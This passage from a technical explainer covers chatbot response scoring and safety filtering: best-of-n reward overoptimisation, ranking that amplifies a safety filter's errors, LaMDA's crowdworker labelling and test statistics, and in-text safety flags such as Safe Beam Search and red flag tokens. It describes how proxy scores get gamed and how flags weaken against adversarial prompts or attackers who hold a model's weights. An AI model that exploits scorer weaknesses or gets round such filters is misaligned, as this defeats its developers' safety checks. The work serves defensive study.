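In the simple case with normally distributed errors, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so extra candidates never lower the expected quality of the selected response. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that this can fail for real scores. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which responses the large model would score higher. They then selected responses with the small models and measured quality with the large one.

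True quality first rose with the number of candidates and then fell, even as the small models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better results. Thoppilan and colleagues didn't vary the number of candidates for LaMDA, so the position of its peak is unknown.

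True quality doesn't always decline as the number of candidates grows. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, it can change direction at most once, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a rise and then a fall for standard best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where quality is the share of correct answers.

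The amount of training data also limits how many candidates are worth drawing. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. This curve levels off instead of falling as Gao and colleagues' does. Both curves imply that drawing more candidates eventually stops helping unless the discriminator improves.

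A safety filter can't fully prevent the problem, because ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a procedure much like LaMDA's, except that separate models generate, filter and rank the responses. They generated 256 responses to each of 714 test prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests. One model filtered the responses at a threshold of 0.95, and another ranked those that passed. A separate classifier then judged whether the selected response was unsafe.

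The unsafe share of responses selected after filtering rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. The increase came from the ranking, because unsafe responses outranked safe ones more often, even though it became rarer for only unsafe responses to pass the filter. When Wachi and colleagues replaced only the ranking model, the unsafe share at 256 candidates was 6.8%. The effect of a larger pool therefore depends on how the ranking model scores the unsafe responses that pass the filter.

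LaMDA could have the same weakness. For example, a witty insult might barely pass the safety threshold and then rank first because of its high interestingness score. Because LaMDA uses the same weights for every score, it might also overrate the quality of a response that it wrongly rates as safe. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this, and their prompts were much more hostile than ordinary conversation.

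One remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of always picking the top scorer. In the worked example, λ = 2 would give B a 51% chance, D 38% and A 11%. With a very large λ, the method almost always picks the top scorer, while with λ = 0 it ignores the scores. Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen λ let them use many candidates and avoid the fall in quality. But finding the right value requires some measurements of true quality, such as human ratings or scores from a stronger model.

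Softer selection matters more when a system scores unfinished responses, because errors can then affect every step. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model writes solutions to reasoning problems one step at a time. The system accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on its scores, rather than always keeping the highest-scoring one. It makes at most five proposals per step and, if it rejects them all, picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. On average, this was more accurate than the paper's comparison methods, including beam search guided by the same kinds of score.

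Softer selection can't remove an unsafe response that has passed the filter, and it may lose some of the benefit of a good ranking. Wachi and colleagues tested a rule that limits how strongly the ranking can favour any response. With the better of their two ranking models and 256 candidates, this rule chose an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for always choosing the top-scoring response.

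## What human raters labelled and what the LaMDA tests showed

LaMDA's discriminator learned from the ratings of crowdworkers, who were paid to read conversations and judge the chatbot's responses. A high sensibleness score therefore predicts that most raters would call the response sensible. Thoppilan and colleagues collected separate ratings of quality and safety to train the model, then had crowdworkers rate its new responses by the same rules.

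### The votes on quality

For the quality data, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with a version of LaMDA about any topic they liked, each 14 to 30 turns long. Five other crowdworkers then answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether each response was sensible. Only those who answered "yes" went on to rate whether it was specific, and only those who answered "yes" to that rated whether it was interesting. A response counted as having an attribute if at least three of the five voted "yes", and a skipped question counted as "no".

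The instructions favoured strict ratings. Raters had to mark a response as not making sense if anything seemed "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong", and to choose the lower rating on any attribute when in doubt. The order of the questions made the ratings stricter still. For example, a surreal joke that three of the five raters found nonsensical couldn't count as interesting, even if the other two enjoyed it.

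The final label doesn't show how closely the raters agreed, since three votes out of five produce the same label as five. If 60% of all possible raters would call a response sensible, a random panel of five gives it at least three votes 68% of the time. If 80% would, it gets at least three votes 94% of the time. A well-calibrated discriminator trained on such labels would give the second response a score of 0.94, even though one rater in five would not call it sensible.

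Thoppilan and colleagues give two sizes for the quality data: 121,000 turns in their main description and 61,000 in a summary table. The larger figure is about 19 turns per conversation, which fits the required length. The smaller is fewer than 10 per conversation, so it may include only LaMDA's turns. Thoppilan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### The votes on safety

The safety objectives list 22 kinds of content that LaMDA should never produce, divided into three groups. The table gives examples from each group and the number of responses that raters labelled as violations.

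| Group | Examples | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Dangerous activities, medical or financial advice, explicit sexual content, shocking profanity | 5,570 |
| Unfair bias | Slurs, comparing people to animals, claims that a group is inferior | 2,560 |
| Misinformation and divisive opinion | Conspiracy theories, claims that contradict scientific consensus, support for a political party | 1,260 |

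The objectives define "unsafe" broadly enough to include sound advice about a loan or a mild preference for one candidate in an election. In one published conversation, LaMDA gives the price of Ford shares but refuses to advise the user whether to buy them.

Google employees and crowdworkers in the United States held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA while its safety filter was off. Some conversations were ordinary, some dealt with sensitive topics, and in others the participants tried to provoke unsafe responses. The conversations contained about 48,000 responses, and three crowdworkers checked each one against the safety objectives. A response counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of the three voted that it was not a violation. As with quality, a "maybe" counted against the response.

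This rule counts votes separately for each objective, so a response could pass even if all three raters considered it unsafe. If one rater objected to violence, another to medical advice and the third to a stereotype, each objective would have two votes for "no violation". Thoppilan and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Of the 48,348 labelled responses, 41,810 (86%) were safe and 6,538 were unsafe. The violations in the table add up to 9,390, so many unsafe responses fell into more than one group.

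### A false claim that sounds good

The three quality attributes are good at identifying dull responses but much worse at identifying false statements that sound plausible. GenericBot, the toy chatbot with two stock replies, would have an SSI of only 23% despite scoring 70% for sensibleness, because none of its responses were specific and so none could count as interesting.

For example, one of LaMDA's developers asked it about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne. Its first draft praised her work and added, "did you know she was one of the artists that inspired Miró?" The claim fits the conversation, is specific to Gascoigne and would interest someone who likes art. But it is almost certainly false, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

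In principle, the quality rules cover this case, because raters should mark a factually wrong response as not making sense. But the instructions told raters to use common sense and didn't mention looking anything up. A rater who didn't know the artists' dates would probably have voted "yes" on all three attributes. A discriminator trained on many such votes would learn to favour claims that sound right to a non-expert. The safety objectives wouldn't help much, since they concern misinformation that could cause harm.

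After the first draft, LaMDA checked the claim by twice sending the query "Miró and Gascoigne" to a search tool. The results didn't mention any influence on Miró, but one described Gascoigne's earlier practice of Japanese flower arrangement. LaMDA replaced the false claim with this fact and added a link to the source.

Thoppilan and colleagues measured this ability separately as groundedness, the share of responses with claims about the outside world that raters could support from a known source. These raters did have instructions to check each claim with a search tool. After fine-tuning for quality and safety, 32% of the largest model's responses that made such claims lacked support, whereas raters in the quality test marked only 7% of its responses as not sensible. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different conversations and an unsupported claim isn't always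 false. Still, a high sensibleness score is probably weak evidence that a response is true. Training the model to search reduced the unsupported share to 27%.

### Results before and after fine-tuning

The results date from January 2022 and describe a chatbot far weaker than current ones. In Google's announcement of the model, Thoppilan and colleagues called their work on measuring safety "very early".

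For the quality test, the models responded to 1,477 short conversations that Adiwardana and colleagues had compiled to test Meena. For the safety test, they responded to 1,458 turns from 1,166 provocative conversations that Google had held back from the safety training data. The table shows the percentage of responses with each attribute for the model with 137 billion parameters. Complete LaMDA is the same model after further training to use the search tool.

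| Measure | Pre-trained | After quality and safety fine-tuning | Complete LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| SSI (average of the three) | 48.6 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |

Fine-tuning for quality and safety cut the share of unsafe responses from 12.0% to 5.4%, or from about 175 to 79 of the 1,458 responses. Specificity rose the most, by 27 points. Interestingness stayed low, at fewer than one in four responses.

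In 2020, Adiwardana and colleagues had crowdworkers respond to the same 1,477 conversations, and other crowdworkers rated 94% of these responses as sensible and 69% as specific. Fine-tuned LaMDA came close to the human score for sensibleness and exceeded the one for specificity. In their own comparison, Thoppilan and colleagues found that LaMDA's responses were interesting more often than those of crowdworkers. They consider the crowdworkers a weak baseline because these workers had little training and no incentive to write well. LaMDA remained well below the human level on safety.

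The training conversations labelled for quality had up to 30 turns, but the test conversations had at most three, so the results don't show how well the model avoids contradicting itself late in a long conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues observed faults that the ratings could miss, such as repeatedly promising to answer a question later or inventing details about the user.

Smaller models gained from fine-tuning too. The fully fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters was safe 93.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the pre-trained model with 137 billion. It also nearly matched the fully fine-tuned 137-billion model on interestingness, at 23.4%. Its main weakness was sensibleness, at 81.8% compared with the larger model's 92.3%. Labels seem to have made up for smaller size in safety, but not in sensibleness. However, Thoppilan and colleagues report the smaller models only before any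 fine-tuning and after all of it, so these results don't separate the effect of the labels from that of the search training.

### How much could be chance

A different random set of test conversations would have given slightly different percentages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the size of this variation. For a proportion p measured on n independent items, the standard error is

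SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the standard error of the difference between two such results is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

The safety test had a sample size of 1,458, which gives a standard error of 0.85 points for the pre-trained model, 0.59 for the fine-tuned one, and 1.04 for the difference between them. The safety gain of 6.6 points is more than six times the standard error of the difference, with a 95% interval of about 4.6 to 8.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. By the same calculation, each of the three quality gains is at least five standard errors.

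The further increase from 94.6% to 95.2% is much less certain. It amounts to about nine responses, and its 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 2.2 points, so the search training may have made the model slightly safer, slightly less safe, or neither. The changes in the three quality attributes are also within two standard errors of zero.

Among the complete models, safety was 93.8% with 2 billion parameters, 93.5% with 8 billion and 95.2% with 137 billion. The difference between the smallest and largest is 1.4 points, with a standard error of 0.84, so the test can't establish that larger models are safer after fine-tuning.

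These calculations treat the models' results as independent, although the models responded to the same conversations. If the models tend to fail on the same ones, comparing them item by item gives a smaller standard error:

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r),

where r is the correlation between their results. Thoppilan and colleagues don't publish the individual results needed to calculate r. For the step to 95.2% to be statistically significant, r would have to be about 0.86 or higher. With r = 0.5, the gain would be only about one standard error.

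Another complication is that some test turns came from the same conversation. Miller found that such grouping can more than triple the standard error when many questions share a passage. LaMDA's safety test averaged only 1.25 turns per conversation, so the effect should be small.

Later tests could measure small differences more precisely without anyone writing new conversations. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), comparing models on the same questions and averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than tests could otherwise detect. For a chatbot, this would mean sampling several responses to each test message, so human raters would have more to read.

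### What the comparison cannot separate

Fine-tuned LaMDA did better on these tests, but the gains don't show how well it scored its own responses. The system filtered and ranked responses at run time, but it also used a retrained generator, which could have produced much of the improvement even if the scores were inaccurate.

Thoppilan and colleagues do not report two tests that would have helped to separate these effects. One would pair the pre-trained generator with the new filter and ranking, and the other would pair the new generator with the old likelihood ranking.

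The LaMDA paper also doesn't report the discriminator's accuracy or AUROC in the main text or appendices. Accuracy alone would have been hard to interpret, since a discriminator that labelled every response safe would have been right on 86% of the safety data. The share of unsafe responses the filter catches and the share of safe responses it wrongly drops would be more useful.

The filter's effectiveness can't be determined from the final safety figure alone, as a rough calculation shows. If filtering was the only change, every message carried the same 12% risk of an unsafe response, and the filter never dropped a safe one, it would need to catch 58% of unsafe responses to bring the rate down to 5.4%. If it also dropped 20% of safe responses, it would need to catch about 67%. If the new generator was safer by itself, a weaker filter could have produced the same result.

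Thoppilan and colleagues also didn't train a separate discriminator on the same labels. Their results support using human ratings to fine-tune a chatbot, but they can't show whether a model that shares its weights with the generator scores responses better or worse than an independent one.

The safety test also closely resembled the training data. Its conversations were new to the model, but they came from the same collection effort, with the same instructions and similar participants. If those participants favoured certain kinds of provocation, the discriminator would have learned to handle those kinds, and the test would not measure how it performs on others.

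Thoppilan and colleagues also tried prompts from outside this collection, which other researchers had designed to expose weaknesses in language models. An automated toxicity score averaged 0.19 for the pre-trained model's responses and 0.14 for LaMDA's, where lower is better. This is limited evidence that some of the improvement carried over to new prompts, although toxicity is only one part of the safety objectives.

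### Rare, delayed and cumulative harm

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants found common problems and few found rare ones. The test's size also makes rare problems easy to miss. If a model gave a disastrous response to one message in 10,000, a test with 1,458 messages would have an 86% chance of containing no such responses. A service that handled a million messages would produce about a hundred.

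Other harms don't appear in any single response. A user might gradually become dependent on a chatbot through conversations that raters would consider harmless individually. Bias can also build up across many users. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely refers to women as chief executives. Each response about a male executive may be acceptable, so a discriminator that scores one response at a time would miss the bias.

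### Severity

LaMDA's safety labels are 0 or 1, so a swear word and instructions for poisoning someone get the same label. The discriminator's score is a probability and doesn't measure severity either. If the discriminator gives the swear word a 60% chance of being unsafe and the instructions a 30% chance, a filter will remove the swear word first. Thoppilan and colleagues also combined all the safety objectives into one measure, so developers can't give some more weight than others.

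A response can also be safe without being of much use. Thoppilan and colleagues print two responses to a user who says they are depressed and asks what to do. The pre-trained model suggested taking a walk, then seeing a friend and, if that failed, a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned model suggested a stand-up comedy show, with the explanation that it would make the user laugh and forget about being depressed. The safety objectives may have favoured the second response, since they prohibit advice about medical issues. Thoppilan and colleagues present the fine-tuned responses as better overall but warn that some are still problematic.

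Later researchers have used graded labels. In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), people rated the severity of harm in responses from 0 to 3, separately from their helpfulness. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Southeast Asia, uses five levels with severities s of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Its score for a text x is the average severity, weighted by the probability of each level c:

h(x) = Σ s(c) × P(c | x).

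This accounts for severity but still reduces the result to one number. A text equally likely to be safe or harmful scores 0.5, the same as one that is certainly in the middle category, "sensitive".

Finer scales also make consistent labels harder to collect. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people rate the harmfulness of prompts on a four-point scale, and the raters agreed most on the clear-cut cases at either end. The paper reduced the scale to two labels for training.

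### Disagreement among raters

Raters can disagree often even with only two labels to choose from. When the *Paved with True Intents* raters relabelled prompts from an existing safety dataset, they changed 27.5% of the labels from safe to harmful or the reverse.

Thoppilan and colleagues didn't examine disagreement among LaMDA's raters. Adiwardana and colleagues had measured it for Meena with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Meena's raters answered almost the same questions as LaMDA's, so LaMDA's quality labels probably contain similar disagreement.

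More direct evidence on safety came in 2023, when Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the last response in each of 350 conversations from LaMDA's safety data. They excluded 19 raters for careless work. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.24 for this dataset.

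Raters disagree so much that a label from three people depends heavily on which three are chosen. If 40% of all raters would call a response unsafe and 60% would call it safe, a random panel of three would have a safe majority 65% of the time and an unsafe majority 35% of the time. The discriminator would have to learn from labels that differ between similar responses for no reason it could find in the text.

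Aroyo and colleagues also compared the crowd's majority vote with labels from Google's trust and safety experts. The two differed for 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. A discriminator trained on the crowd's votes would therefore tend to pass responses that the experts would reject. The crowd may have missed violations that are hard to see without training, or the experts may have applied the rules more strictly than most users would want. The researchers deliberately included a large share of unsafe conversations, so the two groups would probably disagree less often about ordinary ones.

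Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled each rater's safety judgments in this dataset separately, and found that priorities differed between demographic groups and that a majority vote would suppress some views. But *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* reports that demographics were only weakly related to the safety ratings. Both findings could be true if raters differ more within groups than between them. In that case, recruiting a more representative panel would help less than collecting more votes on each response and recording how they split.

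### Norms outside the United States

LaMDA's safety objectives were written for American society, all the safety raters lived in the United States, and the data were in English. Thoppilan and colleagues caution that the objectives aren't universal. For example, whether a remark is rude can vary between countries and between groups within a country.

Aroyo and colleagues had 173 people in India and the United States rate a larger set of 990 conversations. Thoppilan and colleagues recommend involving the communities that will use a chatbot in collecting and labelling its data. Their training format would allow this, since developers could keep the same tags and replace the ratings. However, Thoppilan and colleagues don't expect any single set of objectives and labels to suit groups whose norms conflict.

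## Tags placed before, inside or after the response

LaMDA's ratings come after a response, so the model can score only text it has already written. Developers can also put a tag before the response, to influence what the model writes, or inside it, to mark harmful text while the model is still writing. All three formats rely on next-token prediction. The tag's position determines how much of the response the model has read when it reaches the tag, and how much the system can still change.

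| Position | What the tag can reflect | What the system can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the response | The conversation only | Steer the writing |
| Inside the response | The conversation and the response so far | Stop the response or change its course |
| After the response | The conversation and the whole response | Filter and rank finished candidates |

### Tags before the response

*CTRL* (2019) introduced a language model of the same name that reads a control code at the start of every text. An ordinary model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. CTRL learns p(x | k), where k is the code:

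p(x | k) = Πₜ p(xₜ | k, x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

The developers put a code in front of each raw training text, and the model learned to predict every token from the code and the tokens before it. The code affects even the first token, which an ordinary model generates without any context.

CTRL's codes came from structure already in the data, so they didn't require human ratings. According to *BOLD* (2021), which measured bias in text from several language models, the Wikipedia code corresponds to English Wikipedia, and the Opinion and Thought codes correspond to two sections of the discussion site Reddit.

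*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared CTRL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and about 50 codes, with a different way of steering a model. To get positive or negative text from CTRL, the researchers started the prompt with its code for reviews, followed by a high or low rating. The rating guided what CTRL wrote next, whereas LaMDA's ratings come after the response and evaluate it. CTRL had codes for five of the seven topics in the comparison but none for military subjects or space, and adding a code would have required more training.

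Korbak and colleagues (2023) pre-trained models with tags based on human preferences. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did, in models of about 100 million parameters. A forum post, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, describes a similar scheme that labels every sentence or line of code in the training data as good or bad. To generate a response, the system starts after a "good" tag and sets the probability of a "bad" tag to zero.

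If a model learned perfectly to follow a "good" tag placed before the response, its responses would need no selection afterwards. Suppose 30% of its responses to a message are good without the tag. A system that samples responses and discards the bad ones then needs 3.3 samples on average to find a good one, and a perfect discriminator to recognise it. With the perfectly learned tag, the first sample would be good, and the tag would take very little compute because it adds only one token. But the system sets the tag before the model writes the response and doesn't change it afterwards, so if the model writes a bad response after a "good" tag, nothing in this procedure detects it.

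Training also differs from LaMDA's, which masks unsafe responses. A model that learns from both tags learns to write bad text, but only after a "bad" tag. The protection therefore depends on users being unable to set the tag.

### How a tag before the response implies a score

A model trained this way can also score a finished response. The system computes the probability of the response twice, once after a "safe" tag and once after an "unsafe" tag. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that response r to context c is unsafe:

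P(unsafe | c, r) = P(unsafe | c) × p(r | c, unsafe) / [P(unsafe | c) × p(r | c, unsafe) + P(safe | c) × p(r | c, safe)].

This relation is the basis of GeDi, a method from 2020 whose name is short for "generative discriminator".

For example, suppose that 12% of responses to a message are unsafe, which was the rate for pre-trained LaMDA in its safety test. Suppose also that the model gives a particular response a probability of 0.00001 after the "unsafe" tag and 0.000002 after the "safe" tag. The two products are

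- unsafe: 0.12 × 0.00001 = 0.0000012
- safe: 0.88 × 0.000002 = 0.00000176

and the chance that the response is unsafe is 0.0000012 / 0.00000296 ≈ 41%. Although the response is five times as likely after the "unsafe" tag, it is still more likely to be safe, because most responses are. If half of all responses to the message were unsafe, the same two probabilities would give 83%. The score therefore needs a good estimate of P(unsafe | c) for each message. The model can provide one only if it has also learned to predict the tag from the conversation.

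Written with logarithms of odds, the rule becomes a running total:

ln odds(unsafe | c, r) = ln odds(unsafe | c) + Σₜ ln [p(rₜ | c, unsafe, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) / p(rₜ | c, safe, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)].

Each token adds a little evidence, so the system can read the score at any point in the response. Errors also add up: if the model's probabilities are wrong by about 8% per token, always in the same direction, the error alone multiplies the odds by about five after twenty tokens and by almost ten million after two hundred. Scores for long responses can therefore be extremely confident and wrong. A rating token after the response avoids this build-up because the model learns to predict the verdict in one step.

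The Bayes score also takes more computation. In the earlier example, a conversation of 500 tokens had sixteen candidates of 20 tokens each. If the model wrote the candidates after a "safe" tag, the system already has one of the two probabilities, but it must process all sixteen again after an "unsafe" tag. That means processing at least 320 tokens, compared with 16 for a LaMDA-style safety score. If the tag is at the start of the text, as in CTRL, the system also can't reuse its cache of the conversation, so the total rises to at least 820 tokens.

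### Flags scattered through unsafe text

Maini and colleagues put the tag inside the text and introduced it during pre-training. They trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on web pages and other data that they had scored for harm from 0 to 5. Two classifiers scored each text, and the researchers used the higher score to miss as little unsafe text as possible.

In each unsafe passage, they inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions. The inserted tokens amounted to 5% of the passage's length, or about 20 in a 400-token passage. Safe text contained none. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the safest model.

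The model learns to predict the flags like any other token. Because their positions are random, it can't learn exactly where the next flag will come, only how often flags occur in a given kind of text. A model that had learned this perfectly would give the flag a probability of about 5% multiplied by the chance that the passage is unsafe. A flag probability of 2% would then indicate a 40% chance that the passage is unsafe. The system can therefore use the flag's probability as a score after every token.

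The score may underestimate harm in long responses, a weakness Maini and colleagues don't discuss. An unsafe training passage has only about an 8% chance of going fifty tokens without a flag (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), so the model could learn that a long stretch without flags is evidence of safe text. The flag's probability may then gradually fall too low as the model writes a harmful response that happens to contain no flags. A fixed threshold could miss such a response. A comparison between partial responses of the same length would be much less affected, because the same misleading evidence would lower the flag's probability in all of them.

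### Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues use such a comparison in Safe Beam Search. It works like ordinary beam search, but it checks the flag before choosing which partial responses to keep. At each step, the system

1. extends each partial response with several likely next tokens;
2. looks one token further ahead and reads the probability of the flag after each extension;
3. discards the half of the extensions with the highest flag probabilities;
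4. keeps the likeliest of the rest, up to a fixed number, and repeats the process.

LaMDA's filter compares each candidate with a fixed threshold, so it can pass or reject all of them. Safe Beam Search always discards half of the extensions, even when all of them are safe, and keeps the other half even when all are harmful. It also shares beam search's tendency to favour likely and possibly dull responses, which Meena's developers had found.

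Looking ahead makes the search require much more computation. With ten partial responses and four possible next tokens for each, the model has to process forty extensions at every step, while ordinary beam search would process ten. The extra computation is spent checking extensions that the system then discards.

### What the flags added

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Before any further training, it was 44% for a model with standard pre-training and 11% for their safety-pretrained model. Ordinary safety fine-tuning then brought the rate close to zero for all versions, so the differences seemed irrelevant.

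The differences returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time on GSM8K mathematics problems. These problems are harmless, but training on them weakened the effects of safety fine-tuning. The table shows the attack success rate after this step.

| Pre-training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest texts | 43.8% |
| Safe texts and rewritten versions of harmful ones | 33.6% |
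| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with texts on why harmful behaviour is wrong | 20.0% |
| All of these, with flags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Changes to the data lowered the rate by 18.8 points, and the flags and the search together lowered it by another 11.6. Removing unsafe text without replacing it made the model less safe than training it on unfiltered data. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of exposure to unsafe patterns, which would also hamper a discriminator.

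They then tested a model that learned the flags only in fine-tuning. After training on GSM8K, this model had an attack success rate of about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model that had learned the flags in pre-training. Part of the gap may come from other changes to the second model's pre-training data, since the model with late flags had standard pre-training. LaMDA also learned its tags in fine-tuning, so it could have the same weakness if developers trained it further on something else.

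The safety measures had little effect on the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their effect on unnecessary refusals is less clear. Maini and colleagues found no apparent loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, but in their introduction they mention a modest loss from refusing too often.

### When to introduce the flags

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained more models of the same size on the same kinds of data. They varied only when the flags, rewritten texts and refusals first appeared: at the start of pre-training, after 20% of it, or after 60%. Until then, they trained the models only on safe text. They trained another model only on safe text throughout.

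The best time to introduce the new material depended on how the system generated its responses. With ordinary sampling, the safest models were usually those first trained on the material after 20% or 60% of pre-training. With Safe Beam Search, introducing it from the start of pre-training worked best, including after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Sam and colleagues suggest that longer training with the flags helps the model link the flag to harmful text more reliably, which matters most when the search uses the flag's probability at every step.

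The models' hidden states are consistent with this explanation. The researchers trained a linear classifier on them to tell safe from unsafe web text, and it did best on models that had seen flags from the start of training. Introducing flags earlier in training also led Safe Beam Search to refuse slightly more harmless requests, but a larger share of the remaining responses was helpful.

The result was different in adversarial tests, where prompts contained text optimised to make the model comply. In these tests, Safe Beam Search was markedly safer when the flags had started at 20% or 60%. A flag that is reliable on ordinary harmful text may therefore be less reliable against someone trying to defeat it. Models whose flags started earlier were also trained on more safety material. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so the timing probably mattered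 as well. All their models had 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Red flag tokens

Another design, from 2025, adds a flag to a finished chatbot through fine-tuning. The model learns to give a special "red flag" token a high probability when it is writing harmful text or about to do so. The training loss has three terms:

L = a × [−ln p(flag | harmful text so far)] + b × KL(after the flag) + d × KL(harmless text).

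The first term trains the model to predict the flag in harmful responses. The other two use the KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original chatbot. One applies to the text after a flag and the other to harmless conversations. The constants a, b and d set the weight of each term, and the term for harmless conversations has the largest weight.

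The second term trains the model to continue a harmful response after the flag much as it would have done before, so the flag doesn't make the model refuse. The system has to act on the flag, for example by stopping the response and showing a standard refusal. Learning one extra token changes the model's ordinary writing very little, whereas training a model to refuse changes many of its responses and can make it less useful.

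A system can read the flag's probability at every position and act when it exceeds a threshold. Waiting for the model to write the flag would be unreliable. If the flag has a probability of 0.01 at each position, random sampling has only an 18% chance of drawing it in twenty tokens. Reading the probability requires no extra processing because the model already computes it when choosing the next token. Thresholds in tests ranged from 0.001 to 0.01. Such low values can work because the flag's probability in harmless text should be far lower.

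The tests covered three open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families. They used 159 harmful prompts, too few to reveal rare failures, and a matched set of harmless ones. The flag remained useful against several kinds of adversarial prompting. It also worked in long conversations, although the training examples were single exchanges. It gave much weaker protection against attackers with full access to a model's weights, who could search for inputs that make the model produce harmful text without the flag.

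False alarms are a particular problem for a flag because the system checks it at every token. If each token of a harmless response independently had a 0.1% chance of pushing the flag over the threshold, 18% of harmless 200-token responses would set it off. The real percentage would be lower because errors cluster, but a threshold that seems strict for one token can still be too loose for a whole response.

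The balance of harmful and harmless prompts in a test also matters. Suppose that one response in a thousand is harmful, and that a flag catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly marks 2% of harmless ones. Among a million responses, it would mark 950 harmful and 19,980 harmless, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false. Stopping every marked response would annoy many users for each harmful response it prevented. Instead, the model could reconsider its response after a flag and continue if the alarm was false. Models trained on the red flag token can do this without more training if the prompt includes suitable examples.

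### A response that turns harmful halfway

The tag positions differ most when a response starts well and then goes wrong. Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the model writes a 200-token response. The first 100 tokens contain sound advice, but the rest recommend mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas.

A "safe" tag before the response may make this mistake less likely, but it no longer works as a warning once the model has made the mistake. The tag may also lose influence as the response grows, because the model then predicts each token from a hundred or more tokens of its own text as well as the tag.

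The Bayes score could detect the change, but only gradually. Suppose the first hundred tokens are equally likely after either tag, and each later token is 5% more likely after "unsafe". The estimated chance that the response is unsafe starts at 12% and is still 12% at token 100. It rises to 61% at token 150 and 95% at the end. If the system stopped the response when the estimate reached 50%, the model would already have written more than forty tokens of dangerous advice.

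A flag inside the response can detect harm sooner if the model has learned where harm begins. It might exceed its threshold as soon as the second product appears, and the system could stop there without writing the rest. Maini and colleagues' training doesn't directly teach the model where harm begins, because it scatters flags throughout an unsafe passage, including any harmless beginning. Their flag is better suited to estimating whether the whole passage is unsafe. The red flag token more specifically targets harmful text that the model is writing or about to write.

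Safe Beam Search looks only one token ahead, so even a precise flag may come too late. The sentence that names the second product may look harmless until the name appears. By then, all the partial responses may share the same dangerous opening, and choosing among them can't remove it.

A score after the response is based on the most information. It can take account of both products and the instruction to combine them, even if they appear far apart. But the system has to generate all 200 tokens first and hide them from the user until it has the score, whereas many chatbots display each word as the model writes it. A flag lets the system display text immediately, but some harmful words may appear before the system stops. Holding back the latest twenty or thirty tokens would reduce this risk and add only a short delay.

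Scoring a response only after it is complete also prevents some false alarms. A response might quote a conspiracy theory and then explain why it is false. A flag inside the response could stop it during the quotation, while a score at the end can reflect the explanation. The same applies to a story in which a character makes a threat, or a safety warning that names a dangerous combination of cleaning products before telling the user to avoid it.

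Developers can combine the positions. A tag before the response can improve the candidates, a flag inside the response can stop the worst of them early, and a score after it, as in LaMDA, can choose among the rest. If one model does all of this, the checks aren't independent, because the same weights produce the response, the flag and the score. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful responses. Two independent checks would together miss 1%, but if both missed the same responses, they would still miss 10%.

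## Training answers and self-scores together in one set of weights

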